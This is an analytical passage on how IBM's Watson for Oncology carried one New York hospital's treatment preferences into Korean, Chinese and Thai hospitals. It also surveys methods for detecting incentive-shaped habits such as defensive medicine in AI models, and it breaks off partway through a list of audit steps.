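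## Watson for Oncology: New York treatment habits in Korea and China

Watson for Oncology was software from the American company IBM that recommended cancer treatments. Doctors at one New York hospital taught it which treatments they preferred, and IBM sold it to hospitals in Asia, where drugs, insurance and guidelines were different. Many of these hospitals compared its advice with their own doctors' decisions, which produced unusually many measurements of how well one hospital's expertise applied elsewhere.

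### How the New York doctors trained it

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011, when an earlier version won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM developed the cancer product with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (2017), an investigation by the news site STAT republished in Scientific American, found that the software searched medical journals and guidelines for evidence that fitted a patient, but its recommendations came from the hospital's doctors.

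STAT's reporters sat in on a training session about bladder cancer with three cancer specialists and five IBM engineers. The doctors had to choose what Watson should recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, although there was little evidence for any option. In later sessions they would add real cases from their hospital. Watson learned from these cases which treatment the doctors preferred, not whether the patients lived longer. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it because the hospital had treated so many patients.

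Watson sorted treatments into three groups, according to *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018). "Recommended" treatments were the New York hospital's preferred approach, "for consideration" treatments were evidence-based alternatives, and "not recommended" treatments were those that might be unacceptable.

Watson's training was only partly imitation learning, because it used cases that doctors and engineers had selected or made up rather than large numbers of the New York doctors' past decisions. According to internal IBM documents summarised in KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations resulted largely from training on a small number of "synthetic" cases. This method also affects which incentives could influence the recommendations. A doctor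 will not be paid for treating an invented patient or sued over the treatment, but may still follow habits formed under those pressures.

### Stomach cancer in Incheon

Gachon University Gil Medical Center in Incheon was the first Korean hospital to adopt Watson. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, compared Watson's advice with the decisions of the hospital's specialists for 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer. They measured concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's advice matched the specialists' decision.

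The Korean specialists chose a treatment from Watson's "recommended" group for 27 patients, or 41.5% (95% confidence interval about 30% to 54%). For 30 of the other 38 patients, they chose a treatment that Watson listed as an alternative, in its "for consideration" group. Counting both groups, the specialists and Watson agreed on 57 patients, or 87.7%.

Choi and colleagues give a reason for each of the 38:

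| Patients | Watson's recommendation | Korean decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| After surgery | Chemotherapy with radiation | S-1, an oral chemotherapy drug, alone | 13 |
| After surgery | Capecitabine and oxaliplatin | S-1 alone | 6 |
| Metastatic, listed as HER2-positive | Drug combinations called DCF or FOLFOX | Cisplatin with one other drug | 11 |
| Complex medical history | Ramucirumab and paclitaxel | Radiation, or drugs that had worked before | 2 |
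| Wanted to join a clinical trial | Not stated | Clinical trial | 3 |
| Refused for financial reasons | A biologic drug that national insurance did not cover | Not stated | 3 |

The first three rows cover 30 of the 38 cases and mostly reflect different standard regimens. Korean doctors routinely use S-1, unlike American doctors. Only three patients (8%) refused an uninsured drug.

Insurance may have mattered more than that. Choi and colleagues also write that Korea's national insurance did not cover several combinations that Watson recommended for metastatic HER2-positive cancer, a type that responds to a particular targeted drug. If the lack of coverage decided all 11 cases in the third row, insurance caused 14 of the 38 disagreements, or 37%. The paper's figures aren't enough to tell whether it did, because elsewhere they show only five HER2-positive patients among the 38. Korean rules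 allowed both treatments in the second row, so those six disagreements look like a difference in preference.

### Lung cancer in Beijing and Changsha

*Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology and clinical practice* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covered 165 patients with advanced lung cancer at a Beijing hospital. Watson listed the treatment the patient had received as "recommended" or "for consideration" in 73.3% of cases.

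Two drugs accounted for 28 of the 44 disagreements. Eighteen patients had taken icotinib and ten had taken nedaplatin. Watson included neither drug, and both were approved in China but not in the United States. When Yao and colleagues counted icotinib as equivalent to gefitinib and nedaplatin as equivalent to cisplatin, concordance rose to 90.3%. This seems fair if the drugs in each pair work about equally well, as studies they cite suggest. Most of the remaining patients had received one chemotherapy drug where Watson recommended two. The doctors attributed this to the frailty of patients around 80.

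At the stricter level, concordance was 3%, or five patients, mainly because the doctors had treated these patients between 2014 and 2018, while the researchers used a 2019 version of Watson. That version recommended immunotherapy drugs that China had not approved when the patients needed them. An American hospital's decisions from 2014 would also have matched the 2019 advice poorly.

In Changsha, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) made a more generous adjustment in *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*. They found 65.8% concordance among 149 lung cancer patients, and calculated that it would be 93.2% if Watson offered the local treatments. Most of the increase came from patients who had received radiation after chemotherapy, where Watson recommended both at once. The doctors said that Chinese patients often cannot tolerate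 the two together. That may be a good reason, but the two schedules are different treatments, so allowing for the difference is a bigger step than swapping one drug for a close equivalent. Watson could not handle another 33 patients, and counting them as failures lowers the original concordance from 65.8% to 54%.

### How widely the results varied

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson and reported concordance from 23.2% to 95.8%, although its table includes a lower figure, 11.9%, for 42 stomach cancer patients in a Chinese study. The same study found the highest concordance, 95.8%, for 24 ovarian cancer patients. The type of cancer could therefore matter as much as the country.

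Two other studies at Gil Medical Center covered bowel cancer. Lee and colleagues examined 656 patients with colon cancer. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) included 69 patients with colon or rectal cancer.

| Study | Patients | "Recommended" only | With "for consideration" | After matching local treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
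| Choi and colleagues, stomach, Korea | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% | – |
| Kim and colleagues, colorectal, Korea | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% | – |
| Lee and colleagues, colon, Korea | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% | – |
| Yao and colleagues, lung, China | 165 | 3.0% | 73.3% | 90.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, lung, China | 149 | 42.3% | 65.8% | 93.2% |

The Korean 41.5% and the Chinese 73.3% are based on different definitions, so the gap between them doesn't show that Watson suited China better. When both figures include "for consideration", the Korean one is higher.

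Results also differed within Korea. Wu and colleagues list another study of stomach cancer there, in which 73% of 322 patients received a "recommended" treatment, compared with 41.5% at Gil. Both groups had the same national insurance, though its coverage may have changed between the studies. Different patients, different versions of Watson or the habits of one hospital are more likely than insurance to explain most of the gap.

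### Which disagreements come from incentives?

The studies mention at least five causes of disagreement, and only some of them are incentives:

| Cause | Example | Is it an incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Watson left out icotinib, which only China had approved | Mostly a limit on the available choices |
| Insurance coverage | Korean patients refused an uninsured drug | Yes |
| National guidelines | Korean doctors gave S-1 after stomach surgery | Not in itself, but prices may have influenced the guideline |
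| Patients' biology and health | Frail patients got one drug instead of two | No |
| One hospital's preferences | Watson favoured older drugs for bowel cancer | Not in itself |

When doctors gave reasons for disagreeing with Watson, insurance was usually a minor one. Wu and colleagues describe a Chinese study of breast cancer with 74 disagreements about metastatic patients. The doctors attributed 40.5% of these to a class of drugs that China had not yet approved and 5.5% to a lack of reimbursement. Among patients treated after surgery, they attributed 19.6% of 46 disagreements to reimbursement. However, doctors may understate the role of money because they can stop considering uninsured drugs altogether.

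The Korean doctors and Watson often disagreed even when both followed American guidelines. Kim and colleagues checked both against the guidelines of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. The doctors' choices complied in 97.1% of cases and Watson's recommendations in 88.4%, yet the two matched in only 46.4%. The guidelines often permit several treatments, and the hospitals in Incheon and New York ranked them differently. Much of Watson's advice in Korea therefore reflected one hospital's preferences rather than American practice in general. Danish and Dutch researchers made the same complaint to STAT, and a Copenhagen hospital dropped Watson after its doctors agreed with it in only about 33% of cases.

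Liu and colleagues note that about 15% of lung cancers in Europe and America have a mutation in the EGFR gene, compared with 50% or more in China. This difference need not make Watson's advice wrong for patients who have been tested, because doctors could enter the result into Watson. It matters more for patients without a result, who made up 65% of the Changsha group.

There is only weak evidence that a change in Korean insurance very quickly changed doctors' treatment decisions. In a review, Wu and colleagues report that concordance in metastatic colon cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the national insurer began to pay for biologic drugs, because doctors adopted the drugs while Watson still favoured older chemotherapy. But the abstract of the original study, by Lee and colleagues, gives almost the same two figures, 63.8% and 20.2%, for patients under 70 and patients of 70 or older.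 The review may have mislabelled this age difference as an effect of insurance.

### Why agreement is not correctness

IBM used concordance to sell Watson. In a blog post, it said the software "agrees" with expert doctors in the vast majority of cases, citing 96% agreement for lung cancer at a hospital in Bangalore. Andrew Norden, then a senior doctor at IBM, told Fierce Biotech that the design of a breast cancer study in India could not show whether Watson or the doctors were right, but he thought 90% agreement validated the system as useful.

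Suppose there are two possible treatments, and Watson and the local doctors both choose the better one for the same 80 of 100 patients and the worse one for the other 20. Concordance is then 100%. If IBM corrects ten of Watson's mistakes, Watson is right for 90 patients but concordance drops to 90%, so a hospital that judged the software by concordance would prefer the uncorrected version.

Shared mistakes like these can come from incentives. Kim and colleagues give the example of Korea's national insurance, which pays for 5-FU, a common chemotherapy drug, for some patients with advanced bowel cancer who may not benefit from it. If doctors use the drug because the insurer pays for it, software that advises against it scores lower on concordance even though its advice is better. Liu and colleagues suggest that Chinese patients who suspect their doctors of overtreatment may trust Watson because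 it has no personal interests. That is an advantage where hospitals earn money on what their doctors prescribe, but Watson's advice could still reflect preferences its trainers formed under American payment rules.

Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, made 313 comparisons between Watson's advice and the treatment a patient had received at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. The two were identical in 166. A panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged both options in the other 147 without knowing which came from Watson. They found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 and the local doctors' choice unacceptable in 47.

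Watson did worse, but the local doctors' decisions were also a poor answer key, since their own colleagues rejected almost a third of those they reviewed. Even this design cannot detect an incentive that affects the whole hospital, because the panel defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's usual practice. (The panel never reviewed the identical pairs, some of which may have been wrong on both sides. Several of the co-authors worked for IBM.)

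Patients' survival would be a better test, but the available comparisons are hard to interpret. In one Chinese study of stomach cancer that Wu and colleagues review, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived 30.0 months on average, and the others 16.4. Doctors often depart from standard treatment because a patient is old or very ill, and such patients would die sooner whatever advice their doctors followed. The study adjusted for some differences between patients, but it couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

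### What localisation did

When Gil Medical Center adopted Watson in 2016, NS Medical Devices reported that IBM would work with the hospital to adapt it to Korean guidelines. But the version that Choi and colleagues tested on patients from 2016 and 2017 still recommended treatments that Korean insurance did not cover. The higher Chinese figures of 90.3% and 93.2% don't show successful localisation either, because the researchers changed how they counted, not the software.

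Doctors at Bumrungrad follow Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, and Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme there, told STAT that the hospital had added local treatments to the system. The doctors then had little use for Watson, because it recommended the treatments the hospital had just added. The change raised agreement between Watson and the doctors by removing the outside opinion that might have made the software worth buying.

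The adapted version was more useful in Mongolia, at a hospital in the capital whose doctors included no cancer specialists. Chen, whose company owned most of the hospital, said that its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. A concordance study there would mostly measure how closely the doctors obeyed the software. Patients may well have received better care than general doctors could have given them alone, but their treatment also reflected preferences from New York and Bangkok, and nobody on the staff had the training to notice where these did not fit.

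By about 2019, Watson was "quickly losing popularity" in Korean hospitals, according to Korea Biomedical Review. IBM later gave up part of its health business, which *IBM sheds some Watson Health assets* attributes to a failed strategy of growth through acquisitions. Lohr, in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*, reports that insiders blamed managers from sales and services for not understanding how narrowly engineers had built the original Watson for a quiz show. The advice was also hard to keep current. Mark Kris, the lead trainer in New York, told STAT that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week, much faster than his team could retrain the system. Poor fit abroad was therefore only one of Watson's problems, and its commercial failure is weak evidence of how much that problem mattered.

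### Newer cancer advisers

Chinese developers have since built systems from Chinese guidelines and expert opinion. Wu and colleagues report 93.0% concordance for one such system among 213 stomach cancer patients, while Watson reached 54.5% in a Chinese study of 235 patients. The studies covered different patients, so the comparison is rough. A system built from local guidelines should agree more with local doctors, including where the guidelines reflect what local insurers pay for.

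There is little evidence on whether language models repeat Watson's pattern. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies that compared such models with cancer specialists, but ten were German and none was Chinese. Their search ended in February 2025, so the studies cover older models such as ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4o. The one Korean study found 86.7% agreement for 30 patients with bowel cancer, about the same as Watson's broader figure at Gil. Test design also has a large effect. ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with German breast cancer specialists in 35–50% of cases in one study and 83% in another, each with 20 patients.

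In a 2026 study that Wu and colleagues discuss, ChatGPT-4o differed from specialists over the order of treatments and the choice of chemotherapy for soft-tissue cancers. Watson often differed from doctors in the same ways, but such differences could just as well result from poor medical judgement as from American habits. Language models also learn from text written in many countries, and users can paste local guidelines into the prompt, which improved agreement in a Spanish study of lung cancer. A direct test would be to give a current model the cases of the 19 Incheon patients who received S-1 after surgery, changing only the country and insurance in the prompt. Recommending S-1 for Korea and chemotherapy with radiation for New York would show that the model had learned both customs, while recommending the New York treatment in both places would repeat Watson's mistake.

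### The four questions for Watson

Insurance changed what some Korean patients received, but none of these studies measured how American insurance, drug prices or lawsuits had shaped the preferences of the New York doctors who were Watson's demonstrators. Doctors whose patients can usually get expensive drugs may come to prefer them, but it is hard to explain in this way why Watson favoured older treatments for bowel cancer.

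The New York doctors' preferences certainly entered the training, because IBM asked for them, so the source of the advice is much clearer than it is for a chatbot or Tesla's software. It is unclear how much of what the doctors taught was shaped by incentives, because nobody asked them what they would recommend if an insurer refused to pay.

Some of Watson's odd recommendations were probably errors caused by too few training cases or out-of-date entries, rather than preferences that any doctor held.

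Watson recommended treatments in Korea that the national insurance did not cover, and in China it left out drugs that local doctors used every day. This is the clearest transfer of expert habits in any of the medical cases, but it does not show that American incentives shaped those habits. Watson would have given the same advice if its trainers had ignored money and chosen what they thought worked best. To test whether payment mattered, researchers could give the Incheon cases to doctors at several American hospitals, asking them to assume full insurance and then Korean coverage. If the doctors' preferred treatments moved towards the Korean choices, that would mean payment had shaped at least part of what Watson learned.

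## How to detect a trait that comes from incentives

Watson's advice in Korea came from New York doctors, but nobody could tell whether American payment rules had shaped what those doctors preferred. Most of the other cases leave a similar question unanswered. Answering it requires data from people working under at least two sets of rules, and some confidence that the groups differ in little else.

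### One subtraction and what it assumes

An analyst has records of the doctors in the earlier example, who test a patient when p(B + L) ≥ c. If the test costs c = 5, their 2% threshold for the chance of disease p gives only the sum of the patient's benefit B and the doctor's legal protection L:

B + L = 5 / 0.02 = 250.

The analyst cannot divide the 250 any further, because B = 250 with L = 0 and B = 10 with L = 240 both fit the records perfectly.

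Now the analyst obtains records from a second place, where patients cannot sue and doctors test from 5%. There L = 0, so

B = 5 / 0.05 = 100, and L = 250 − 100 = 150.

The two thresholds give (B + L)/c = 50 and B/c = 20, so an analyst can tell that L is 1.5 times B without knowing c.

The subtraction assumes that B and c are the same in both places. Suppose patients in the second place gain more from treatment, so B = 125 there. Its doctors then start testing at 4%, and the analyst wrongly concludes that L = 125. A more expensive test in the second place causes an error in the other direction.

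| Second place, where L = 0 | Threshold there | Estimated B | Estimated L | True L in the first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients, same test | 5% | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Patients gain more (B = 125) | 4% | 125 | 125 | 150 |
| Test costs more (c = 6) | 6% | 83 | 167 | 150 |

An engineer who used the estimates in the second row to remove the effect of lawsuits from the first hospital's rule would set the threshold at 4% instead of 5%. Patients between 4% and 5% would still get tests that only the lawsuits had justified.

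Nothing alerts the analyst to an error, because two equations in two unknowns have a solution in all three rows. A third regime provides a check. If a reform halves L in the first place, the true values give a predicted threshold of 5/(100 + 75), or 2.86%, and the wrong ones give 5/(125 + 62.5), or 2.67%. Detecting that difference would require a great many patients near the threshold. An incentive that is the same everywhere, such as a fee for each test, remains part of the estimate of c however many liability reforms the analyst studies.

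### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Researchers have proved general versions of this arithmetic for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In their setting an agent moves between states, such as the stages of a patient's illness, by choosing actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that make an observed policy optimal and found that there are usually very many. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if every action a satisfies

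(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent expects from each state onwards, so the condition means the agent never gains by switching to another action for one step.

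Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from the fact that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no decision in any environment. Experimental ambiguity is when rewards fit the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

An experimenter can remove the second kind by watching the same agent in specially designed environments. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering direct choices. For every other state, it then offers a choice between that state and a gamble on the best and worst, and adjusts the odds to determine the state's value. With d states and a tolerated error of ε, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. But the experimenter needs complete freedom to decide where each action leads. In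 a simulated maze where the experimenter could only build walls, the best reward estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5 at its least accurate square, on a scale where the largest reward was 10.

Nobody can redesign a doctor's world like that, so it matters that two existing environments can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents who choose better actions more often but not always. For one such agent, they prove that an observer can assign any value v(s) to each state and still find exactly one reward that fits:

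f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

T is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a, the sum runs over all states s′, and λ measures how random the agent's choices are. With n states, n numbers therefore remain free. Cao and colleagues then take two agents that have the same reward but discount the future differently or whose actions have different consequences. If the two environments differ enough, at most one reward fits both agents, up to an added constant.

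In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues give a test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁T¹ and I − γ₂T², one for each environment, side by side, then stack the results for all actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. There are 2n unknowns, one value per state for each agent, and the rank is one less because the constant cannot be determined. In practice, researchers have to estimate the transition probabilities, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small estimation errors can change the rank.

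They also prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if some part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and everything else, as the seasons do. In the simplest case, this is harmless. If a doctor is happier in summer, an observer can't recover that part of the reward from the doctor's test orders, but it doesn't affect those orders either.

These theorems require both agents to have the same reward, but a liability law seems to change the doctor's reward. One way to avoid this problem is to treat a lawsuit as an event whose probability depends on the law. If a lawsuit costs the doctor 15,000 and follows 1% of missed diagnoses, the expected cost per missed diagnosis is L = 150. A law that prevents lawsuits lowers the 1% but doesn't change how much the doctor dislikes being sued. However, if patients in the second location gain more from treatment,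 the rewards differ and the theorems don't apply.

#### When the doctors are wrong

The results so far also assume that the agent pursues its reward competently, or with a known kind of randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any reward and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because a planner that pursues a reward and one that avoids the opposite reward produce the same behaviour and are about equally simple. Observing the person in more environments may not help either.

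A realistic version of their result can arise in the testing example. Suppose that doctors everywhere overestimate each patient's risk by a factor of two, and that the true values are B = 50 and L = 75. They test when 2p(B + L) ≥ 5, which again gives thresholds of 2% with lawsuits and 5% without. The analyst again concludes that B = 100 and L = 150, and recommends a 5% threshold, although 10% would be best for patients. The analyst cannot detect the mistake by studying further liability reforms, since both explanations predict the same threshold at every level of legal protection. Asking the doctors to estimate their patients' risk could reveal it, provided that they act on the estimates they give.

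Even this analyst is right that lawsuits lowered the threshold from 5% to 2%. Detecting a trait shaped by incentives is easier than recovering a reward, because it only requires showing that behaviour changes with the rules while the task stays the same. Correcting the trait may also require recovering the reward.

#### When people respond to one another

Drivers and police each adapt to what the other does. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, as poachers respond to rangers' patrols. It proves that in some of these games, no method that observes responses to only one fixed strategy can guarantee, with a probability above one half, that the leader's loss from choosing a poor strategy will fall below a certain amount, even with unlimited observations.

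A leader who varies the strategy to learn does much better. After K rounds the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as many rounds roughly halve it. This guarantee assumes that the researcher knows which features of the game the follower cares about. In a simulated anti-poaching task, Bergerault and colleagues' method did about as well as the alternatives they tried, or better.

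Recordings from a town where the police always watch the same junctions have the same weakness as observations of a single patrol plan. Local driving data would be more informative if the police varied their patrols. Merging adds another difficulty because it is a game between drivers. To predict behaviour in a new game, Waugh and colleagues had to assume that people who are good at getting what they want in the old game will also be good at it in the new one, and they note that this may not hold. For example, drivers who merge skilfully at home may merge badly in a town whose customs they have not learned.

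### Training on data from before and after a rule change

If researchers can train models themselves, they can look for the effect of a rule directly:

1. Choose a rule change that is known to have altered what people did.
2. Draw equal numbers of records from before and after it, without dates or anything else that reveals the regime.
3. Train one model on each set, with the same design and settings.
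4. Give both models the same new cases and compare their decisions.
5. Do all of this again for a place where the rule did not change, and subtract the difference found there.

China's abolition of the drug mark-up would suit this test, because township health centres lost the mark-up a few years before county hospitals did. The American emergency-care reforms would suit it badly, because doctors hardly changed their behaviour in response, so the two models would behave alike even if each had copied its doctors perfectly.

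Suppose the township models recommend an average of 4.0 drugs per patient when trained on the earlier records and 2.5 when trained on the later ones, while the county models recommend 4.1 and 3.8. The average falls by 1.5 drugs in the township models and 0.3 in the county models, which leaves 1.2 to attribute to the reform. This difference could still be due to chance, because training starts from random numbers and two runs on identical records give slightly different models. If the average varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4, a comparison of four single models has a standard error of 0.8, and 1.2 is not convincing. Training each model 16 times reduces the standard error to 0.2. The researchers should also draw a new sample of patients for each run, or they will miss the variation due to which patients were sampled.

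The new cases also need to include plenty of borderline patients, since the models will agree about most of the others.

The test fails if something else, such as a guideline or the price of a scanner, changed at the same time in only one place. It also understates the incentive's effect if old habits persist in the "after" records. Taking those records from a few years later reduces this problem but leaves more time for other things to change.

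A carmaker could run the test on junctions where a town has installed stop-sign cameras. However, the cameras may be visible in the recordings, so a clone could learn to stop fully where it sees one and roll through everywhere else, as the drivers presumably did. Editing the camera out of the images would then show the effect of enforcement without a second model.

### Changing only the law or the payment in a prompt

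An auditor can test a language model without new training by stating the regime in the question. The simplest test changes only the country in a set of cases, but a model told that the patient is in Seoul may adjust for different disease rates, guidelines and drug prices as well as for different courts. It is better to vary the country and the law separately. The table gives invented figures for the share of 200 cases in which a model recommends a scan.

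| What the prompt states about the law | Patient in the United States | Patient in Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Patients can sue | 60% | 50% |
| Patients cannot sue | 52% | 43% |

The law accounts for at most 7 or 8 of the 17 points between the top left and bottom right cells, but an auditor who compared only those two cells might attribute the whole difference to lawsuits. If a control sentence about the hospital's car park also lowers the American figure by 5 points, only about 3 of the 8 points can be attributed to the law.

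Because every cell uses the same cases, the auditor can count how many answers changed in each direction. In a fall from 60% to 52%, for example, 20 patients might lose a scan and 4 gain one. If the sentence had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 0.2% of the time. With 60 losses and 44 gains, the fall would still be 8 points, but the changes would mostly show that the model is unstable. The same grid works for payment, with a salaried doctor in one row and a doctor paid per scan in the other.

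As with the hint about lawsuits, a model's reaction to the law does not show that its ordinary advice is defensive. The model may have learned to react this way from articles criticizing defensive medicine, or from surveys that found high rates of it, and could then react more strongly than doctors do.

The lack of any reaction is even easier to misread. A clone trained in a single state will keep testing from 2% regardless of the prompt. An auditor who mistook this consistency for neutral advice would approve the model that had copied the trait most faithfully.

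### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Researchers can give both versions of an open-weight model the same unfinished doctor's letter and compute the probability that each version assigns to "I recommend a CT scan" and to "no imaging is needed". They can then compare the ratio of these probabilities between the versions, without reading continuations one by one.

Suppose the model gives the scan 40% of the probability on these two endings before the later training and 65% after it, and that doctors who face no lawsuits would order the scan for 30% of such patients. The earlier version then exceeds those doctors' rate by 10 points, and the later training added another 25. Copied caution can explain at most the 10 points in the earlier version, and some of those may come from exam-style cases or the wording of the letter.

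Safety training does not account for all of the 25 points either. After the first stage, developers usually train a model to follow instructions, please its users and avoid harm, and a single before-and-after comparison measures only their combined effect. Comparing versions saved between the stages would separate the effects.

The model can also keep copying people after the first stage of training. If a developer pays American doctors to write model answers or grade the chatbot's advice, the model can learn the habits of their practice from them too. Anyone using the comparison would then mistake those habits for an effect of safety training. A developer could check for this by having doctors from a country with few lawsuits grade the same answers under the same instructions. If the two groups disagree mainly about tests for low-risk patients, the chatbot's later training probably contained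 some defensive medicine.

### Checking how often the extra tests find disease

To judge whether the extra tests are worth having, an auditor needs to measure their yield, the share that find the disease. None of the methods so far does this. Mullainathan and Obermeyer measured the yield of heart-attack testing in 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. They trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, then sorted new patients by predicted risk and checked their outcomes.

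On average the tests looked worthwhile, at $89,714 per year of life saved, but the cost was about $1.35 million for the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk and about $46,000 for the fifth with the highest. If the hospital had refused to pay more than $150,000 per year of life saved, it would have dropped 62% of its tests.

The testing example shows how averages can mislead. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 tests, 700 for patients with a 20% chance of disease and 300 for patients with a 3% chance. The tests find 149 cases, a yield of 14.9%, far above the 5% needed to justify a test when B = 100 and c = 5. The auditor has to examine the 300 lower-risk tests separately to see that they fall below 5%.

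To audit a model, one would replace the doctors' decisions with the model's recommendations and calculate the yield within each band of predicted risk. But many of the recommended tests have no results, because no doctor ordered them, and the patients whom doctors did test tend to be sicker than their records suggest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that their risk model, taken at face value, implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would produce 2,738 positive results, about ten times as many as the hospital's tests had found in the same sample. They consider this number implausibly large.

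The yield among patients whom doctors tested is therefore likely to make a model's extra tests look more useful than they are. If even those patients rarely had the disease, the extra tests are probably wasteful, but a high yield is only weak evidence that they are useful. For untested patients, Mullainathan and Obermeyer measured later harm instead. In the group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% of untested patients had a serious cardiac event or died within 30 days, far above the 2% at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. An auditor can use the same measure to find patients whom a model wrongly leaves untested.

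For tests that don't look for a single disease, it helps to check how predictable the result was. In *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests*, Xu, Hom and colleagues (2019) studied 191,506 inpatients at three American academic hospitals and identified common laboratory tests whose results a model could predict beforehand. An order recommender that keeps suggesting such tests adds cost but little information.

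There is no agreed figure for how high a yield should be. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, a study of emergency patients on Medicare, states that "optimal diagnostic yield remains undefined". *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* takes tests that find nothing as a sign of overuse, but notes that groups with little testing may have more missed diagnoses. A hospital could easily raise its yield by testing only patients who are obviously ill.

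An auditor also cannot infer a motive from yield, since the five doctors who tested from 2% risk upward for different reasons would all have the same yield. The pattern across patients narrows the possible motives somewhat. Mullainathan and Obermeyer prove, within their model, that doctors who judge risk accurately and gain privately from testing may test some groups too much but never test any group too little. To isolate the effect of liability, an auditor would again need two regimes, and could compare the least promising tests that military doctors order for soldiers with those they order for soldiers' spouses, who, unlike soldiers, can sue. If fear of lawsuits lowers the threshold for testing, the spouses' tests should find disease less often.

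### Tracing outputs to training examples

Training-data attribution traces a model's output to the training examples that contributed to it. If a chatbot advises scanning a patient with an ordinary headache, an auditor might use attribution to look for the documents that made that advice more likely. Most methods use the model's parameters to estimate how the output would change if one document counted slightly more or less in training, which avoids retraining the model for each document.

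Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, note that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the training mixture are different interventions, so an estimate of one's effect may not hold for the others. They also distinguish showing that certain documents contributed from explaining why. If the documents behind the headache advice mention lawsuits, their influence may still come from a shared style or list of symptoms.

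An experiment on toxic language by Coalson and colleagues, which Matlin and colleagues discuss, shows that ranking documents can be badly misleading. The researchers ranked a small language model's training documents by their estimated influence on toxic output. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words or from odd words in harmless documents. When the researchers instead suppressed about 2% of word fragments, chosen more carefully, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

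Defensive medicine would be harder to trace than toxicity, which is visible in the text. A doctor who orders a scan for fear of a lawsuit writes "CT to exclude a bleed", as does one who suspects a bleed. Attribution could find both notes but would not show which was written because of that fear. The habit is also spread over thousands of notes, so removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and Matlin and colleagues warn that adding up the scores of single documents does not give the effect of the group. Hospital records include a date and a place, so an auditor can estimate the combined influence of all the records from one regime, and then check the estimate by training without them.

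Checking attributions by retraining takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or a month on eight processors. Skipping the check is risky because different methods can point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim and leave out the negative results from the others. A company sued over its chatbot's advice would have a reason to do this. An auditor should therefore name the method before seeing any results, and preferably use two.

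### An order for an audit

It makes sense to start with the easy steps that can end an audit early, and to write down beforehand which result would count against the incentive as the cause of the trait.

1. **Look for evidence about people.** Find a natural experiment on the incentive and work out which decisions it should affect. If a large change in the rules left people's behaviour as it was, there is probably nothing for a model to copy, and the audit can stop.
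2. **Rule out settings and faults.** Check the cut-off on an order recommender, the speed offset in a car and what the software detected. If the trait disappears once these are corrected, the training data did not cause it.
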